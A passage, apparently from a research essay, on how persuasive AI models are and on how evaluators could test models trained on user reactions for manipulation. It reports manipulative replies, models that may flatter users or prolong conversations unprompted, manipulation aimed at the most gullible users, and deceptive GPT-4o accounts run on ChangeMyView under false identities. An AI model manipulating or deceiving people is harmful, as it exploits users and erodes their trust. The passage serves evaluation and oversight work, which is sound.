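Linch argues that AI models have had little visible influence outside experiments, though we should expect to see more if they can outperform professional persuaders. Linch estimates that AI models' persuasive ability in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and holding attention, is somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. The estimate relies more on a general impression of real-world effects than on the experiments, which Linch considers contrived. In the fundraising experiment with professional canvassers, for example, people were deciding what to do with a £1 bonus.

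Researchers also pay participants to read and reply, whereas a campaign has to get people's attention first. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) considers this the harder task, along with changing views that people already hold. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A saving of 25–52% would be valuable to a campaign but not revolutionary.

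Engagement training could weaken this argument, because it is best at winning attention. Nextdoor used click data to bring more people to its site, and Chai used its users' behavior to make conversations longer. Nobody has to buy the attention of someone who already talks to a chatbot every day. But keeping people talking only creates an opportunity to persuade them, and a model trained for engagement may not be good at using it.

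Laboratory tests can also underestimate what a model could do, because researchers have to follow ethical rules. Researchers in Zurich did not follow such rules when they secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on ChangeMyView. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, while GPT-4o had ranked at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI measured ratings of written arguments. The accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counselor.

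The lack of visible effects is weak evidence, because there is no control group for society as a whole. Even in a randomized test of political advertisements, Coppock and colleagues could not rule out an effect large enough to decide a close election. A chatbot that made its users slightly more certain of their existing opinions would be even harder to detect from outside.

Effects on policy opinions mostly faded in the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, but some effects last. Linch cites an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, a reduction that persisted two months later. How long an effect lasts may depend on the subject and on what people hear afterward, which is another reason to follow up with participants.

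### Testing a model trained on reactions

Evaluators should compare each model with the version from before it was trained on reactions. A single score of 8.8% for manipulative replies doesn't show whether the manipulation came from pretraining, fine-tuning or the instructions. Testing after every stage with the same instructions would show this. Evaluators also need to test the whole product, because best-of-n selection can change what users see without changing the model. If a company lets customers fine-tune its model on their own engagement data, evaluators need to test those versions too.

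Some of the tests should give the model no persuasive goal. In the experiments by Akbulut and by Sabour, the manipulative models got their aims from instructions. A model trained on reactions may try to please people or keep them talking without being told to, even when they only want help with a decision, and testing it with ordinary requests is the best way to find out.

Prediction, emotion, belief and action each need a separate score:

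| What training may improve | How to test it | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting reactions | Pick the more successful message in randomized or closely matched pairs | Use accounts and dates absent from training |
| Causing emotion | Ask readers how they feel before and after | Do not use likes as a substitute |
| Changing beliefs | Measure opinions before, after and months later | Include a control group that reads about something else |
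| Changing actions | Offer real choices about money, time or signatures | Include choices with a meaningful cost |

Running experiments with people after every training run would be too expensive, but automatic checks can help developers decide when to run them. An automatic check needs about 1,400 independent replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in manipulative replies from 8.8% to 12% at the usual significance level. An experiment needs about 17,000 people per group to have the same chance of detecting a rise in donations from 12% to 13%. A developer could run the automatic check at every stage and keep the experiments for major releases and versions that the check flags. It should also test some versions that pass, because a model that rarely gives manipulative replies may still have considerable influence on people.

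Averages can hide harm to a minority. If a model learned to manipulate only the most gullible 2% of users, and the share of them who changed sides rose by 40 percentage points, the overall rate would rise by just 0.8 points. That is too small to detect with groups the size of those in the DeepMind policy experiments, where the margin of error for changing sides is about 6 points. Simulated users with different backgrounds can help researchers find this kind of targeting, which they can then look for in records of real conversations.

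A model that judges manipulation should not be trained on the same reaction data as the model it evaluates. Evaluators can also use several judges built on different models and compare a sample of their verdicts with human judgments. Akbulut and colleagues checked theirs against 5,401 annotations from crowd workers and others from experts and their own team.

Outside evaluators can do much of this only if developers disclose how they use reaction data. Evaluators would need to know which signals a company collected, at which stage it used them, how much weight it gave each one, and whether it also used them to decide which version to release. Developers could disclose all of this without publishing anyone's posts or conversations. OpenAI explained the role of thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update only after withdrawing the update.
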